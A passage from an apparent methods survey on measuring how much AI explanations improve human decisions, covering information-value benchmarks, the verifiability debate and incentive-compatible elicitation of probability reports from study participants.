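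The method also fails when there is no correct answer, but this excludes fewer studies than one might expect. In a classic experiment, participants read proportions from charts. Although they don't decide anything in the everyday sense, the task counts as a decision problem because the true proportion varies between charts and the researcher knows it.

Researchers who want to apply the method to someone else's experiment often find that the paper doesn't report the full scoring rule. For example, it may not mention that participants who failed an attention check weren't paid. Researchers also need the joint probabilities of signals and states. These are easy to estimate by counting when there are two kinds of highlight, but much harder to estimate when the signal is a whole image or document, because almost no two are alike.

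## How much an explanation can add to what the user already sees

In the classifier study, the highlight is worth 0.088 points per prediction because participants can't see the rest of the document. If the researcher showed the whole document beside the label and the highlight, and kept the scores the same, the highlight would be worth nothing to an ideal user. Guo and colleagues prove that any explanation computed from a model's input and prediction is worth nothing to an ideal user who sees both.

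Anyone who has the document and the label could run the highlighting software and produce the highlight. So for every policy that uses the highlight, such as checking whenever it falls on a page header, some policy that uses only the document and the label leads to the same action every time. The highlight therefore can't raise the best possible score. It can't lower that score either, because the user can ignore it.

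This is a special case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. One signal is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other, possibly by adding random noise, without knowing the state. Blackwell showed that the original signal is at least as useful as the garbling in every decision problem. Because the definition allows noise, the theorem covers LIME, which alters its input at random and can explain the same prediction differently on two runs. The model's prediction is also a garbling of the input, so an ideal user who sees everything the model saw doesn't need the prediction either.

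The result doesn't apply to the original classifier study, where the highlight shows participants part of a document they can't otherwise see. It also requires that the user know which model is being used. An auditor trying to determine which of two models wrote a text might learn something from the model's internal features that the text doesn't reveal, because those features depend on the model as well as the text.

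In an earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues illustrated the result with house sales in Ames, Iowa. An ideal agent who knew a house's age, number of bedrooms and exterior material gained nothing from a SHAP explanation of a model's output. An agent who saw only the output did gain, because the explanation contains details about the house that the output leaves out.

### How explanations help people who are not ideal

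Real users don't know how every possible document relates to the chance of an error. An expert who could always tell from a careful reading whether the label was wrong would average 0.88 with or without the highlight. A participant who skims the document and gets the right impression 70% of the time would average 0.742 if he checked when the label seemed wrong and accepted it when it seemed right. He could average 0.788 by following the highlight instead, even though it contains nothing that isn't in the document.

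Guo and colleagues call such a person *misinformed*, meaning that he in effect receives a blurred version of the input. An explanation helps him if its connection to the state is easier to work out than the input's. They argue that anyone who presents an explanation implicitly assumes that its connection is easier to work out.

Guo and colleagues also describe a *misoptimizing* agent, who has the right probabilities but chooses actions with some noise, perhaps for lack of time. It is less obvious how an explanation could help this agent, because the agent has nothing to learn about the state. They suggest that the explanation may help the agent judge how likely the prediction is to be correct and decide how much to rely on it. In a pricing task, for example, the agent could move a hasty estimate most of the way towards a prediction that seems sound, and only a little towards one that doesn't.

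An explanation can't help in either of these ways if the user knows nothing about how signals relate to states. Such a user would find a highlighted page header no more suspicious than a highlighted sentence. The explanation would have to state the probability itself, such as a 63% chance that the label is wrong. Most explanations therefore depend on the user having some idea of what a sensible reason looks like.

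### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. In their paper's lay summary, they say these show whether the task holds useful information for an explanation to bring out, whether any of it is missing from the decisions people already make, and whether people decide better once they have the explanation.

The *theoretic value* is the best score possible with the full input, minus the rational baseline, R0. The *human-complementary value* is the best score possible with the input and people's decisions, minus the best score possible with their decisions alone. The *behavioural value* is the average change in people's scores when they get the explanation, measured in a randomised experiment.

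The expert and the skimmer provide the numbers for an example:

| What an ideal agent sees | Best average score |
|---|---|
| Only the 30% error rate (R0) | 0.700 |
| The skimmer's decision | 0.742 |
| The highlight | 0.788 |
| The skimmer's decision and the highlight | 0.788 |
| The whole document | 0.880 |

The theoretic value is 0.880 − 0.700 = 0.180. Guo and colleagues split it into an *independent* part (0.088 here), which the explanation conveys by itself, and a *contextual* part (0.092), which is available only to someone who also uses the input. The human-complementary value is 0.880 − 0.742 = 0.138, of which the highlight conveys 0.046 by itself.

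The name "theoretic value of explanation" is slightly misleading because, when users see the full input, this value depends only on the input and the scoring rule. It is therefore the same for a good highlight and a random one. Researchers can use it to show that a task is worth studying, but not to choose which explanation to use. The independent part does differ between explanations, but an explanation with a small independent part could still be useful if it directs people to the right part of the input.

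The behavioural value can be negative, for example if a highlight reassures people about wrong labels. It can also exceed the theoretic value. Participants who would check everything and score 0.600 without the highlight might follow it and score 0.788. Their gain of 0.188 would be slightly more than the theoretic value because they started below R0.

The first two values can be calculated before anyone runs an experiment with the explanation, although the second requires a sample of people's unaided decisions. In the Ames example, the theoretic value was a reduction of 24.2 percentage points in the average pricing error, but the complementary value was only 9.0 points. Guo and colleagues used a simple formula fitted to real sale prices in place of people's decisions. Actual people may know much less about what houses are worth, so the example illustrates the calculation but provides little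 evidence about house buyers.

### Information that people don't already have

A model can be accurate and still tell users little that they don't know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that better benchmark scores suggest a model's output is worth more by itself, whereas assisted users care about the joint value of the output and their own information. In extreme cases, two signals are useless separately and decisive together. For example, if a user wants to know whether two coins landed the same way up, seeing one coin doesn't help, but seeing both gives the answer.

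*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* tests whether complementary value predicts how much people benefit. 421 online participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised their estimates after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers labeled two of the six facts about each house "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants couldn't interpret them. One model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that participants understood. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the first model's predictions could reduce the squared error of people's own estimates by about 1.8 times as much as the second model's could.

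Participants' errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with the first model and 6.0 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among participants who got no explanation, the second model helped slightly more. The first model helped more only when participants saw a new kind of explanation, an ordinary SHAP display with highlights on the facts that supplied information missing from people's estimates. For the first model, adding the highlights increased the reduction in errors from 5.9 points to 6.9, but for the second model it decreased the reduction from 6.2 points to 5.3.

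These results support complementary value less strongly than the paper's summary suggests. The information was available, but people seem to have needed help finding it. The significance tests also count each participant's 12 answers as separate observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The paper acknowledges that the researchers created the complementarity themselves by disguising two facts.

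The same paper reanalyses four earlier tasks in which 1,088 participants gave their confidence in an answer before and after seeing an AI system's confidence. An ideal agent that combined the AI's confidence with people's first answers could have reduced squared error by 0.09 to 0.18. People's squared error actually fell by 0.014 to 0.058, or roughly 12% to 37% of the possible reduction. In a deepfake-detection task, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's first answers about 15%. People's revised answers contained only about 30%, so they would have done better to copy the AI.

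The more recent *ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to point out information in a text that existing decisions don't reflect.

All these calculations can go wrong if people know something that isn't in the input, as a radiologist might after speaking to the patient. Guo and colleagues propose a test for such private knowledge. The researcher calculates the best score attainable from the input alone, then recalculates it with people's decisions added. If the score rises, people know something that the input doesn't contain. With images and text, though, the score could also rise because the researcher's simplified version of the input left out something that people could see.

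### Chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues apply these ideas to the biopsy decision described earlier, with the score for not ordering a biopsy fixed at 0.5. The state is whether two blood tests indicate that the patient has cardiac dysfunction. The physician sees a chest radiograph and a model's risk score, along with a LIME explanation, a SHAP explanation, or a pair of similar cases.

The theoretic value is about 0.12, which Guo and colleagues compare with a baseline roughly four times as large. But a percentage of the baseline, like a percentage of the best score, depends on where the scale starts, so a comparison with perfect knowledge is more informative. Under this scoring rule, perfect knowledge can add at most 0.25, however common the disease is. The radiograph therefore supplies at least about half of the possible gain, so the task clearly leaves room for better decisions.

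The explanations themselves, however, contain little information that is missing from the radiologists' judgements, so any help they give would have to come mostly from improving how physicians read the image.

Nobody asked the radiologists to decide on a biopsy or predict a blood test result, so Guo and colleagues inferred these judgements from the radiologists' written reports. They took eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs, and used a rule-based classifier to turn them into decisions, which left out any subtler remarks. A radiologist's actual judgement might therefore contain more of the information in the image, and the explanations would then have even less to add.

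*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* studies predictions rather than explanations, using radiographs and reports from the same database. Each of five image models supplied at least 20% of the available information value beyond what the reports contained. The reports also contained information that the models' predictions lacked.

### Estimating the values for images and text

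Counting how often each state occurs with each signal does not work for radiographs, because no two are identical. If every image appears only once in the dataset, an agent who has learned the dataset can look up the state for each image and get a perfect score, so the benchmark would be just as high if the images were random noise.

Grouping similar images or documents reduces this problem. Suppose the documents in the classifier study contained no information at all about whether the labels were wrong, so that the true best score was 0.700. A researcher who sorted them into clusters and worked out the best action for each cluster would get these results on average:

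| Documents per cluster | Apparent best score | Score of the same policy on new documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.670 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.649 |
| 50 | 0.702 | 0.695 |

With small clusters, the researcher would find a large value of information when the true value is zero. The low scores on new documents show the mistake.

Guo and colleagues automate this check. They first cluster the explanations of cases with the same prediction, then cluster the inputs within each of those groups. Because of this order, an input's cluster determines its prediction and its explanation cluster, so the garbling result still holds. They estimate the probability of each state in each cluster from training cases and score the resulting policy on both training and held-out cases. They reject a clustering if its training score exceeds its held-out score by more than a set tolerance (0.01 in the X-ray example),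 and keep the one with the best overall score among those that pass.

Clustering also discards information. If a cluster contains both healthy and enlarged hearts, the ideal agent can't tell them apart, but a radiologist looking at the original image can, so the agent's score is no longer an upper limit on the radiologist's. Guo and colleagues therefore say that participants, like the agent, should see the clustered version, which might be a composite made by superimposing all the images in a cluster. The researcher also has to compute the prediction and explanation from the clustered version, because otherwise these could reveal details of the original.

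This keeps the comparison valid but makes the task much less realistic, since no radiologist works from composite images. It also can't be applied to completed experiments, such as the two text-classification studies that Guo and colleagues reanalyse. For studies that show participants the originals, it is safer to treat the clustered benchmark as an estimate of what participants can gain from the input than as a strict limit.

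Another approach is to train a model to predict the state from the signal and treat its probabilities as the ideal agent's. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* tried this on the chest X-rays with three standard methods and got values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 on a quadratic scoring rule. The highest is over 40% more than the lowest, on the same data. The paper proves that the estimate can fall only slightly short when the model's probabilities closely match the actual frequencies. The method that gave 0.108 matched them best, but the proof still allows its estimate to fall short by up to 0.052.

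### When the scoring rule is uncertain

The values also depend on the scoring rule, which researchers may not know exactly. Doctors, for example, may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a younger patient than in an older one. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the values under many rules and take the lowest.

Researchers can compare two signals without trying every scoring rule. When there are two states, any decision problem is equivalent to one in which people report a probability under a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than the probability they believe. Every such rule is a weighted combination of *V-shaped* rules. A V-shaped rule has a single cut-off, and all that matters is whether the reported probability is above or below it. If one signal is worth at least as much as another at every cut-off, it is worth at least as much in every such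 decision problem. Of the five X-ray models, VisionTransformer passed this test against all the others, so a hospital choosing between them on this evidence wouldn't need to settle its scoring rule first.

Taking the lowest value is less useful for deciding whether a single explanation is worthwhile. Guo and colleagues define the worst case over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, and at both ends every signal is worthless because no information can change the decision. At a cut-off of 0, for example, someone should act however small the probability is. The worst case is therefore always zero unless researchers restrict the range. In the original classifier study, a researcher might be confident that the cut-off for checking lies somewhere between a 20% and a 50% chance of error. Under the V-shaped rules, which put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the highlight is worth 0.147 at a cut-off of 40%.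 Its lowest value in that range is 0.080, at a cut-off of 20%.

### Do explanations have to let users verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze and draws the route. Tracing the route with a finger is quicker than finding one, so the user can accept correct routes and search for a route only when the AI's is wrong. The user could benefit even if the AI were less accurate than people on average.

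Most explanations don't give the user a quick way to check a prediction. If an AI system highlights the phrases that led it to call a film review positive, the user may find them convincing and miss the final sentence, which says the film was terrible. If the reasons are bad, the prediction may still be correct, so the user has to solve the problem from scratch. Highlighting can verify an answer in other tasks, such as when the system says where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace.

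Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced this result; in three of these, the combination beat both, but it also did so without explanations. However, the pattern rests on five positive cases, and Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already public. They also limit their claim to decisions about individual cases, and accept that explanations may be useful for other purposes such as debugging.

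Guo and colleagues reply that verification is necessary only for users who know nothing about how signals relate to states. Other users can benefit from an explanation that doesn't establish whether the answer is correct, depending on what they already know and how they fall short of the ideal. In the classifier study, for example, the highlight doesn't establish whether a prediction is correct, since 37% of predictions with implausible highlights are correct, but following it still beats any policy that ignores it.

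This reply isn't quite fair to Fok and Weld, though. Guo and colleagues treat verifiability as if it meant stating the chance that the AI is correct, but the route through the maze includes no probability. The route helps only people who know what a valid route looks like, and Fok and Weld say explicitly that verification requires knowledge of the task. They also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, and think that an explanation can help by making verification easier. They could say that the highlight does this by showing participants which predictions are worth checking.

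The garbling result narrows the disagreement further. Anyone who can see the maze could in principle work out the route, so an ideal user gains nothing from being shown it. The route helps people because searching a maze is hard for them, and Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of help for misinformed agents. The two sides still disagree about how often explanations that fall well short of letting users verify an answer are informative enough, and familiar enough to users, to improve decisions. The evidence so far favors Fok and Weld, since explanations have added little on average, but most of those experiments didn't establish how much decisions could have improved.

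Fok and Weld also suggest an experiment to test their view, in which the user has to say which of a maze's three exits is closest. They predict that drawing only the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit won't help people and AI together do better than either alone, because the user would still have to search for the other two routes. They predict that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits will help them do so.

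## Asking users for probabilities

Asking for probabilities would distinguish Carla, the clerk who knew which letters were suspicious but accepted them anyway, from her two colleagues. It would also detect learning too slight to change a decision. Suppose implausible highlights lead a participant in the classifier study to raise her estimate of the chance of error from 30% to 38%, just below the 40% cut-off for checking. She still accepts everything, so her decisions look the same as those of someone who ignored the highlights.

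Her probability reports would look different. If she reports 38% for implausible highlights and 20% for plausible ones, she can tell them apart. Researchers can credit her for this by calibrating her reports, which means calculating how often the predictions that received each report were wrong.

### What to ask about

The question should be about whether the label on this document is wrong, because that event decides the payoff. Some similar questions don't measure the same thing. Checking always yields the right answer, so if asked "How confident are you in your decision?", a user who checks could say 100% whether she put the chance of a wrong label at 45% or 95%. "How often is the model wrong?" measures the user's prior. "How much do you trust the model?" can't be scored because it has no correct answer.

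Asking people about their own answers can also change those answers if the researcher pays for accuracy. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then states the probability that she got it right. Suppose she thinks one option has a 40% chance of being correct and each of the other three has a 20% chance. Under the quadratic rule described below, she earns an average of 0.76 for her stated probability if she chose the likeliest option, but 0.84 if she chose one of the others, because she can be more certain that an unlikely option is wrong. This gives her a reason to choose an answer she thinks is less likely to be correct. *The Counterfactual Scoring Rule* (2026) proposes a payment scheme for such cases that adds questions whose answers don't depend on what the participant did.

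The classifier study avoids this problem because nothing the participant does affects whether the label is wrong. But if the researcher pays for both the decision and the report, the participant can still use one to hedge the other. A participant who has accepted a prediction loses if the label is wrong, and can reduce that loss by overstating the chance of error. Researchers usually address this by paying for only one of the two, chosen at random afterwards.

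### When to ask, and in what format

Asking for a probability before and after the explanation shows how much each person's estimate changed. It also accounts for different starting beliefs, such as those of radiologists with different patients. In the classifier study, though, a participant who has seen only the label should say 30% every time, so one question at the start is enough.

Asking people for a probability before they see an explanation may also change how they respond to it. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data*, showed 4,800 people survey estimates, such as the share of residents in assisted living who have dementia. Only some participants stated their beliefs before seeing the data. Kim and colleagues report that asking for the prior can by itself bring people's later beliefs closer to what Bayes' rule implies. A study that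 always asks first could therefore make an explanation look more useful than it would be to people who weren't asked.

Researchers can avoid this by having one group report probabilities without the explanation and a separate group report them with it. They then need more participants and can measure only the difference between the groups' averages, so an explanation that raised half the participants' probabilities and lowered the other half's might appear to have no effect. A compromise is to ask most participants both before and after they see the explanation, and ask a smaller group only afterward.

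It also matters whether the question comes before or after the decision. A participant who has just typed "63%" may notice that it is above the cut-off and check a prediction she would otherwise have accepted. If the question comes after the decision, someone who has accepted the prediction may give a low number to appear consistent. Researchers can randomise the order to measure its effect, but they also need a group that only makes decisions, because only that group's scores show how people decide when they aren't asked for probabilities.

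Asking users to type a whole-number percentage into an empty box is simple and doesn't suggest an answer. Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, suspect that clickable sliders produce inexact responses.

### The quadratic rule

The best-known way of paying people for accurate probability reports is the quadratic scoring rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. Let *q* be the reported probability that the prediction is wrong. The score is:

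1 − (1 − *q*)² if the prediction is wrong

1 − *q*² if the prediction is correct

Someone who believes the probability is *p* expects to score:

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the score otherwise. The rule is therefore *strictly* proper, meaning that the honest report is the single best one.

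The same formula shows that the rule gives participants little incentive to avoid small misreports. A misreport lowers the expected score by the square of its size, so being off by 0.1 lowers it by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the true belief. If the most a participant can win on a report is $8, that misreport costs them 8 cents on average.

The incentive to read the highlight is larger. Someone who reports 30% every time scores 0.067 less on average than someone who reports 63% for implausible highlights and 10% for plausible ones. Still, *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that the quadratic rule can be far from the best way to reward the effort of getting informed. Under a V-shaped rule with its cut-off at the 30% prior, also on a scale from 0 to 1, reading the highlight would raise the average score by 0.18. But that rule would reward users only for reporting on the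 correct side of 30%, so the researcher would miss most of what they want to learn.

### Scoring reports by the payoff of the decision

The payoffs for accepting and checking can also be used to score the probabilities users report. Wu and colleagues define a scoring rule based on the decision problem, in which a report earns what the best action for that probability would have earned. In the classifier study, reporting a 40% or lower chance that the prediction is wrong counts as accepting it, and scores 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Reporting a higher chance counts as checking and scores 0.6.

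This rule is proper, because an honest report always leads to the action that is best given the participant's belief. It isn't strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of 40% lead to the same action. For a participant who correctly believes that the chance of error is 63%, the two rules compare as follows:

| Reported chance of error | Average score, induced rule | Average score, quadratic rule |
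|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.485 |
| 30% | 0.368 | 0.657 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 63% | 0.600 | 0.767 |
| 73% | 0.600 | 0.758 |
| 95% | 0.600 | 0.666 |

Under the induced rule, this participant would have no reason to say 63% rather than 50% or 95%. Researchers should therefore pay for the reports under a strictly proper rule and evaluate them under the induced rule. This is the exception to the principle of judging participants by the rule that determines their pay.

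The quadratic rule is unsuitable for the evaluation because it penalises errors that don't affect the decision and only lightly penalises some that do. A participant who reports 95% for implausible highlights and 1% for plausible ones is overconfident, but her reports still lead to the best action in both cases. Another who reports 39% for implausible highlights is closer to the truth on those cases, but her report leads to the wrong action. The induced rule also puts scores on the same scale as actual decisions, where the prior alone scores 0.700 and the ideal user scores 0.788.

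### Paying in chances instead of money

The quadratic rule rewards honesty only if people want to maximize their average payment. A risk-averse participant can do better by moving her report towards 50%, because this brings the two possible payments closer together. For example, someone who values money by its square root and believes an event has an 80% chance of happening does best by reporting about 74%.

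Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, avoid this by giving participants a chance to win a fixed prize. The participant reports a probability, and once the outcome is known, the researcher squares the error. The researcher then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if the squared error is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is therefore one minus the squared error, which is her score under the quadratic rule. Since she either gets the prize or doesn't, she should maximise her chance of winning whatever her attitude to risk.

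Hossain and Okui found that people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than when they received the quadratic score in money. They had each participant use both rules. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when each participant used only one rule.

An earlier version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, notes that the rule fails if participants have some other stake in the event. So does every other scoring rule, unless the researcher knows how participants value money. Hossain and Okui thought such a stake unlikely in a laboratory, but a researcher who also pays for accepting correct predictions creates one. This is another reason to pay for either the decision or the report, but not both.

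### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

The binarized rule quickly became the preferred method in experimental economics. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then tested whether the rule's incentives encourage people to tell the truth.

Danz and colleagues told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a computer would pick either a red or a blue urn, and that the chance of red was, for example, two in ten. They then asked for the probability that the urn was red. Anyone who understood the question knew the answer, so they counted any answer other than the stated chance as a false report. Participants then saw two balls drawn from the urn, one at a time, and made a new guess after each. They did this ten times, and the prize was $8.

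All participants learned that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. The full-information group also read how the rule worked and saw their chances of winning change on screen as they moved a slider. A second group got all of this plus a calculator that combined those chances into a single figure. A third group learned nothing about the chances, and a fourth group got only a short verbal description of how the prize was decided. Each group had 59 or 60 people.

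| What participants knew about the chances | False reports, all priors | False reports, priors other than 50% | Of these, moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

People who could see the incentives lied or erred about twice as often as people who couldn't, and the errors averaged about 17 percentage points. In the full-information group, 85% of participants misreported the prior at least once.

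This is probably because the incentives look different to participants than they do in theory. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70%, those chances become 91% and 51%. Giving up five percentage points to gain fifteen looks attractive, but it lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83%. One participant wrote that he mostly stuck to 50% because this guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. Each guess had a one in 15 chance of being paid, so misreporting by ten points cost only about half a cent on average.

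Danz and colleagues checked whether the incentives were responsible by offering 162 other people the same pairs of chances as a plain choice between lotteries, without mentioning beliefs. Most didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. The problem also occurred with the ordinary quadratic rule, not just the binarized one: information about the incentives raised the share of false reports for priors other than 50% from 25.6% to 39.2%.

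Participants in another group started without information about the incentives, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their guesses had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues interpret this as more evidence of a pull towards the centre. Their figures don't really support that interpretation, because by the end only 8.7% of reports for priors other than 50% had moved towards 50%, while 27.5% had moved towards the nearest extreme. The result still supports the broader finding that people report less accurately once they learn about the incentives.

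When people report probabilities closer to 50% than they believe, their answers can hide real differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning a contest. The gap in the reported chance of winning was 15 percentage points when participants had no information about the incentives, but only 4 points, and no longer statistically significant, when they had it.

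In a study of explanations, the same bias would make people seem to have learned less than they did. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved about 29% of the way to 50% for priors of 20% and 80%, and 15% of the way for priors of 30% and 70%. Shifts of this size in the classifier study would turn beliefs of 10% and 63% into reports of about 21% and 61%, and shrink the gap between plausible and implausible highlights from 53 points to 40. Each report stays on the same side of the 40% cut-off as the belief behind it, so the score under the induced rule would still be 0.788.

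### Replies and newer comparisons

Healy and Kagel got quite different results when they compared the binarized rule with a price list and with a version that gave no details of the incentives. Each row of a price list offers a choice between winning $8 if the event happens and winning $8 with a fixed chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The row at which a participant switches to the fixed chance shows her probability. The researcher plays out one row at random.

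When the true probability was 60%, 96.6% of individuals reported it correctly under the binarized rule, 91.7% with the price list and 92.1% without details. For a coin flip, the figures were 84.8%, 91.5% and 93.7%. Healy and Kagel also had participants work in pairs, and they read the pairs' chat messages. Of the 61 pairs that used the binarized rule, 18 showed signs of experimenting with the payoff calculator or departing from a stated belief, compared with 5 of 61 for the price list. These signs appeared on only a few questions, and Healy and Kagel conclude that most misreports come from confusion rather than strategy.

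They also tried a rule under which anyone who believes an event is more likely than not should report 100%, but 89.8% of individuals still reported the true 60%. Many people apparently report what they believe whatever the payment scheme. This is reassuring, but it also means that strict properness may contribute less to honest reports than we would expect from the theory.

Healy and Kagel ask readers not to conclude that the Pittsburgh result fails to replicate, because their design differed in many ways, including typed answers and a larger display of the question. They suggest that the Pittsburgh slider may have produced inexact answers. That can't explain the main finding, since participants who knew nothing about the chances used the same slider and made half as many false reports. Ignoring errors of up to five points still left 40.6% of the full-information group's reports false for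 priors other than 50%. More plausibly, constantly changing payoff figures distracted people from a probability shown in small type.

Other evidence is mostly on the side of Danz and colleagues. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, ran the same kind of test on the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a close relative of the price list, and also found more false reports when participants knew the incentives. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the pull towards 50%, but by reanalysing the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new experiment with 140 participants and recruited eight, so it settles nothing. In an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, the more sophisticated payment schemes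 did not always produce better data than simply asking, according to the summary in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

The two camps disagree, but their results point to much the same procedure. Researchers can truthfully tell participants that an honest report gives them the best chance of winning the prize, describe the mechanism in the instructions, and keep payoff figures off the screen where people answer. Healy and Kagel would use a price list because it works under weaker assumptions about how people combine probabilities, although a misreport lowers the chance of winning only half as much as it does under the binarized rule.

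Participants need to know the scoring rule for accepting and checking because their best action depends on it. When they report probabilities under a strictly proper rule, the honest report is always best, so participants who know this can do without the formula. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about hiding incentives that are supposed to motivate people, though only one of their 60 uninformed participants took up the offer to see the details afterwards.

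They suggest asking a coarser question instead, such as whether the probability is above the cut-off that matters. In the classifier study, this would identify a participant who believes the chance of error exceeds 40% but accepts anyway. It would miss the one whose estimate rose from 30% to 38%, so it can't replace a full probability report when the aim is to measure how much people learned.

### Whether reports match the beliefs behind decisions

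People may honestly report a belief that did not guide their decision. In a 2008 paper, *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play 14 two-player games with three actions each, and state how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. In almost half of the games, on average, participants did not choose the action that was best given their stated beliefs. Someone choosing at random would pick that action a third of the time, so the stated beliefs predicted participants' choices only modestly better than chance. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker concluded that people thought more about their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

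Something similar could happen with explanations. A participant may glance at a highlight, accept the prediction, and study the highlight properly only when asked for a probability. She then reports 63%, and the researcher concludes that she had the information but didn't act on it, when she got it only after accepting the prediction. The mismatch may be smaller here because judging whether a label is wrong takes less imagination than predicting an opponent's move, but a researcher can't assume that.

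If the question makes people think harder, asking it before the decision should change what they do, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that stating beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later actions. In experiments where people decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, Rachel Croson found in 2000 that asking for beliefs lowered contributions, while Simon Gächter and Elke Renner found in 2010 that paying for accurate beliefs raised them.

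Researchers can check whether asking for a probability changes decisions by comparing the group that reports one first with the group that only makes decisions. If the first group averages 0.76 and the second averages 0.72, asking has produced almost half the benefit that the highlight can offer, and 0.72 is the right score for judging how people use the highlight in practice. If the two groups score alike, asking probably hasn't changed decisions much on average, although people may still think harder when reporting a probability than when deciding.

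### Rounding, answers of 50% and practice

Participants who round to the nearest 10% change their reports by at most five points. Under the quadratic rule, this lowers their expected score by at most 0.0025, so they have little reason to be more precise. Rounding becomes a problem when beliefs lie near the cut-off, which is 40% here. A belief of 44% should lead to checking, but the rounded report of 40% counts as a tie. In the classifier study, rounding doesn't affect an ideal user's decisions, because beliefs of 63% and 10% become 60% and 10% and stay on the same sides of the cut-off. Researchers can check that ideal beliefs are far enough from the cut-off before they set the payoffs.

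Answers of exactly 50% are harder to interpret, because people may mean that the chances are even or that they have no idea. Healy and Kagel note that such default answers are more common when researchers don't pay for accuracy. Showing participants the details of the incentives can also make these answers more common. In the urn experiment, when the correct answer after the draws was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports from participants fully informed about the incentives were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% of reports from those who knew nothing about their chances of winning.

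In the classifier study, a participant who doesn't know what a highlight means should report the 30% prior. If she reports 50% every time instead, the induced rule has her check everything, which earns 0.600. If she actually accepts everything, she earns 0.700, so her reports would look worse than her decisions. Researchers can ask everyone who reports 50% whether they mean an even chance or are unsure, and repeat the analysis without the unsure answers.

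Practice questions with known answers help to catch such problems early. Before showing any document, a researcher can state that 30% of predictions are wrong and ask for the chance that the next one is wrong. Someone who doesn't answer 30% may have misunderstood the question or overlooked the figure. Healy and Kagel warn that very easy questions can make participants suspect a trick, so one wrong answer isn't a strong reason to exclude anyone.

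After each practice prediction, participants can learn whether the label was wrong, but it is better not to show them what their report earned. In the urn experiment, false reports increased among participants who saw the chance of winning that each guess had earned them, but not among those who learned only which urn the computer had picked.

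## Dividing the shortfall into information missed and information misused

A participant in the classifier study reports a 35% chance of error whenever the highlight is implausible and 25% whenever it is plausible. Both estimates are far from the true error rates. Since both are below the 40% cut-off, she accepts every prediction and averages 0.70, the same as someone who never looked at the highlights. She isn't using the information in the highlights, but her reports contain it. A colleague who saw only those reports, and knew how earlier ones had turned out, could average 0.788 by checking the prediction whenever she reports 35%.

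Wu and colleagues measure how much information participants have extracted by working out what such a colleague would earn. This is the *calibrated score*.

### The calibrated score

Calibrating the reports gives the researcher an error rate for each reported probability, and that rate determines the best action. The average score from taking those actions is the calibrated score, written RQ when it comes from reported probabilities:

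RQ = Σ_q *p*(*q*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *q*) *S*(*a*, *s*)

Here *q* is a reported probability, and the formula is the same as for RV except that the report replaces the signal. This participant reports 35% for the 38 predictions in 100 that have implausible highlights, and 63% of those predictions are wrong. The participant reports 25% for the other 62, of which 10% are wrong. RQ is therefore 0.788, the same as RV.

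RQ is never below R0, because the colleague can ignore the reports. It also can't exceed RV in the long run if participants know nothing beyond the signal, because their reports are then a garbling of it. It therefore divides a participant's shortfall in two:

Extraction loss = (RV − RQ) / (RV − R0)

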